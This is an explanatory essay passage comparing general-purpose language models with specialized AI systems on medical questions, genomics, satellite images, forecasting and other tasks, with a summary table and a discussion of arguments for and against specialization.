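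General models still led on medical benchmarks in early 2026. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that they consistently outperformed models specialized for medicine, although the medical models did well for their size. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models also outperformed two products that doctors use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the version in *Nature Medicine* compared the two products with newer general models, and the general models again did better.

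According to the peer review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026), a reviewer of the first version submitted to the journal said the design had "fundamental flaws" but accepted that general models might well score highly on standard tests.

The result reversed when physicians judged answers to real questions from other physicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed 149 physicians pairs of answers without saying which system had written them. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models that could search the web: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician judged answers to questions from their own specialty.

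OpenEvidence came first for accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, physicians preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest about equal. Across all three models, its wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Its lead was largest on quality of sources, at 38.8 points, which is plausible for a product built to help doctors find evidence.

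OpenEvidence had some advantages. The 620 questions came from its own users, who may bring it mainly the questions it handles well. The company also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. However, Feng and colleagues planned the analysis in advance, and OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account. It also led on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, although its margin in accuracy fell to 14.1 points.

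Feng and colleagues compare their study with one in which general models did better. That study used questions from an enterprise version of ChatGPT and 12 physicians from one institution, who graded each answer separately. Each set of questions may therefore have suited the kind of system it came from. Feng and colleagues did little to adapt their prompts to each general model, so a method like Medprompt might have narrowed the gap. For now, OpenEvidence seems better at answering the questions its users ask, while general models do better on standard medical tests.

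### Genomes, satellite images and forecasts

*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared foundation models in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting with much smaller models trained only on data for the task at hand. A foundation model is a large model trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. In these three fields, most foundation models are trained on only one kind of data, so they are general within a field.

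For genomes and satellite images, a program automatically adjusted an ordinary convolutional network to each task. On 18 genomics tasks, the resulting networks averaged 0.761, ahead of the best foundation model at 0.725. Some of the foundation models they beat had 2.5 billion weights and had been trained on trillions of letters of DNA. On satellite images, the small networks scored 77.9, slightly below the best foundation model's 78.8.

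The forecasting result is the most surprising because the winning idea is so old. Autoregression predicts the next value in a series from a weighted sum of recent ones:

next value = c + a₁ · (latest value) + a₂ · (value before it) + … + aₚ · (value p steps back)

Suppose p is 2, c is 0, a₁ is 0.7 and a₂ is 0.3. If the latest value is 10 and the one before it was 20, the forecast is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Existing software usually used at most about five past values. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, which gave a model with only 513 adjustable numbers. Its average error was 0.551, compared with 0.538 for the best foundation model and 0.896 for the older automatic method.

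As in olympiad geometry, comparison with a weak baseline had made the newer approach look better than it was. But the study doesn't compare specialists with chatbots. The closest evidence it cites is earlier work that found language models adapted to forecasting often did worse than models trained only on the time series. The study is also two years old, and newer foundation models may have pulled ahead.

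### Twelve tasks compared

The table combines these cases with the earlier ones. The delay is the number of months between the specialist's result and the general model's. A plus sign means the general models had not caught up by the latest test.

| Task | Specialist and date | General model and date | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo, March 2016 | No adequate test | Unknown | Not tested |
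| Chess | AlphaZero, December 2017 | Best reasoning models, April 2026 | 100+ | Not matched |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, July 2020 | OpenAI's research model, November 2026 | 76+ | Not matched |
| Medical exams | Med-PaLM 2, May 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, November 2023 | 6 | Matched with tools |
| Protein design | RFdiffusion, July 2023 | OpenAI's research model, November 2026 | 40 | Matched with tools, on OpenAI's preliminary figures |
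| Olympiad geometry | AlphaGeometry, January 2024 | No recent test on the same problems | Unknown | Not tested |
| Olympiad proofs | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Claude Fable 5, on the July 2026 problems | 24 | Probably matched with tools |
| Programming contests | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, February 2025 | 5 | Matched with tools |
| Genomics | Small trained networks, November 2024 | No chatbot tested | Unknown | Not tested |
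| Satellite images | Specialized foundation models, November 2024 | No chatbot tested | Unknown | Not tested |
| Forecasting | Specialized foundation models, November 2024 | No chatbot tested | Unknown | Not tested |
| Doctors' questions | OpenEvidence, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, June 2026 | 0+ | Not matched, though another study disagrees |

General models have been adequately tested against the specialist on 7 of the 12 tasks. They matched it on 4 and fell short on 3. They used tools in all four matches, so no general model has matched a specialist unaided. In programming and medicine, though, the specialist had similar help, so the general model's use of tools is less of a weakness there than it sounds.

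In none of the four cases is the general model known to have relied on training for the specific task. Protein design is the least certain case, because OpenAI hasn't said what biological data it used to train its research model. The language models trained to play mahjong may have matched a specialized system after task-specific training, but 50 games are too few to establish that.

Two judgment calls could change the count. Without OpenAI's preliminary protein design result, it would be 3 of 6. If the study that favored general models on clinical questions is right, it would be 5 of 7. General models may therefore have caught up on anywhere from half to about 70% of the tested tasks in this small collection.

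The delays are even easier to misread. The four matches took 5, 6, 24 and 40 months, with a median of 15. But this leaves out the tasks on which general models are still behind, which are exactly the ones with long delays. Adding chess and protein structure gives

5, 6, 24, 40, at least 76, at least 100

and the median rises to 32 months, halfway between 24 and 40. Nobody has to guess when the two unfinished cases will end, because both have already lasted longer than 40 months. The clinical comparison can't contribute to this calculation because its specialist and general models took the test at the same time.

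Some of the delay also has little to do with the difficulty of the task. AlphaZero appeared before the first GPT model, so the chess figure includes time when no general language model existed. GPT-4 was already public when Google published its Med-PaLM 2 results, so the six months in that row measure how long it took someone to find a better way to prompt an existing model.

Another bias is that a list of famous specialists probably understates how often general models lead. People remember AlphaGo and AlphaFold because they did something nothing else could, and such tasks are probably harder than average for general models too. When a general model is the first to do a task, no specialist becomes famous for it, so the task is left off the list. Even the Tiny Recursive Model, which impressed people with its ARC scores, was already behind Grok 4.

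Publicity can also bias the count in the other direction. Companies have much more reason to publish a test when their general model wins than when it loses, and OpenAI supplied the figures for two of the four matches. These biases don't cancel out exactly, and the table doesn't show what would happen on a task picked at random.

### What the matched tasks have in common

General models learn mainly from text, which may explain why they caught up first on tasks such as medical exams, programming and proofs. But being able to write a task as text doesn't seem to be enough. OpenEvidence still came out ahead on doctors' questions, which are also text, and chess moves and protein sequences are easy to write down too.

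Whether a model can write out useful intermediate steps may matter more. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without generating text. Jev had the best score of 20 models on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of school science. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, it came last with 75.0%, 17.7 points below the median of six leading language models. Even Mistral-7B, a small model that trailed Jev by at least 13 points on every other benchmark, narrowly beat it.

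Li and colleagues suggest that language models do better because they can work through the calculation before choosing an answer. They didn't test this by making the other models answer immediately, but they cite an earlier experiment in which asking GPT-4o to reason step by step added 1.5 points on a benchmark of general knowledge and 19.1 points on a version that required more reasoning. This helps explain the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where a written solution can contain much of the work, but nobody has found an equally useful way to write down how a protein folds.

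Automatic checking is another likely reason. A computer can run a program against tests, and Lean can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for being right without paying experts to grade it. Chess is even easier to score, but general models are still bad at it. A reliable reward helps only if developers use it, and they have much more reason to train a model on programming, which customers pay for, than on chess, which free software already plays far better than any person. The models fine-tuned to play card games suggest that training could narrow the gap in games, although this is still a guess for chess.

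The format of the data probably matters too. General models usually handle text and photographs, whereas satellite images contain measurements outside visible light, a forecasting task may consist of thousands of numbers, and the answer to a protein structure problem is a list of positions in space. The results on protein design complicate this explanation, because OpenAI's model had to propose shapes there too. However, design allows more than one acceptable answer.

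Cost can keep people using a specialized system even when a general model can do the same task. The forecaster with 513 parameters is thousands of times smaller than many of its rivals, so it may remain the sensible choice even if a chatbot matches its accuracy. But specialized systems aren't always cheaper to run. Medprompt called GPT-4 five times per question, while Med-PaLM 2 could need 44 calls. Similarly, o3 wrote about a thousand programs per problem, while o1-ioi wrote 10,000 per subtask.

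### The case for continued specialization

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the best system for an important task will usually be one that specializes in it. They sum up their view by saying that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry.

They begin with the No Free Lunch theorem, which rules out a learning algorithm that is best for every problem. They add that any real system has limited computation and memory, so using more on one task leaves less for the others. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes the model worse at another. AlphaFold is their main example of what focusing on a single problem can achieve.

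The theorem implies little about real tasks. Most possible problems have no pattern, and it doesn't matter if an algorithm does badly on those. The tasks people care about have a lot in common. Learning to program, for example, may help with mathematics. If so, training one model on both costs less than training two separately. In the card-game experiments, transfer sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

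There is even a statistical result that favors learning tasks together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who also argue for specialization, present it as one of the best arguments against them. In Stein's paradox, someone measures k separate quantities, where k is at least 3. Each measurement has random error with variance σ². The obvious approach is to use each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity. A standard formula does better on average by shrinking them all toward zero:

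estimates = (1 − (k − 2) · σ² ÷ S) × measurements

Here S is the sum of the squared measurements. If the measurements are 3, 4 and 0, and σ² is 1, then S is 25 and the multiplier is 1 − 1 ÷ 25 = 0.96, so the estimates are 2.88, 3.84 and 0. The expected total squared error is lower than with the original measurements, even if the three quantities are unrelated, such as the price of tea, the height of a tree and the weight of a dog.

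The guarantee applies only to the total, so the estimate of any one quantity can get worse. A general model might therefore be the better choice across many tasks while a specialist remains better at one of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that the result ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. In practice, someone could add misleading data on one subject and damage the model's answers on another.

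The results in the table are mixed for Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction. Chess, protein structure and doctors' questions support it. Programming contests and medical exams don't, at least against o1-ioi and Med-PaLM 2, and olympiad proofs probably don't either. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that these comparisons are unfair because the general models were newer or had more training. They argue that a specialist wins when both systems have the same resources, and none of the four matches controlled for resources.

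*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* comes closer to such a test. Training for programming contests raised its model's score before any rounds of revision from 130 to 291. But OpenAI's general models had already reached the gold level on the same contest without such training. Developers can often justify spending far more on a general model because it has many uses, and that extra spending may outweigh the advantage of specialized training.

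Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general model could match specialists because it "internally recovers specialization". Many large models send each piece of text through only some of their weights, which they count as internal specialization. This makes their prediction much harder to refute, because any successful general model might be specialized internally. Marcus's category of learned hybrids has the same problem.

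Their answer to Sutton's bitter lesson is more persuasive. They agree that built-in knowledge becomes less useful as computing power grows, but say that a system can still benefit from focusing on one subject. Recent protein models fit this well. SimpleFold dropped most of the biology and geometry in AlphaFold 2's design but still trained only on proteins. The programming results fit less well, since o3 didn't use o1-ioi's hand-designed procedure and was less focused on contests.

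People may not have to choose between specialized and general systems. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists into larger systems, and a chatbot that runs AlphaFold already works this way. Such a chatbot wouldn't count as a general model matching a specialist, but a biologist who needs a structure has little reason to care. Protein structure, the main example Goldfeder and colleagues use, is the clearest test of their argument. If a general model matched the best specialists at predicting structures without calling a folding network or training specially on proteins, the best predictions would no longer require a focus on proteins.
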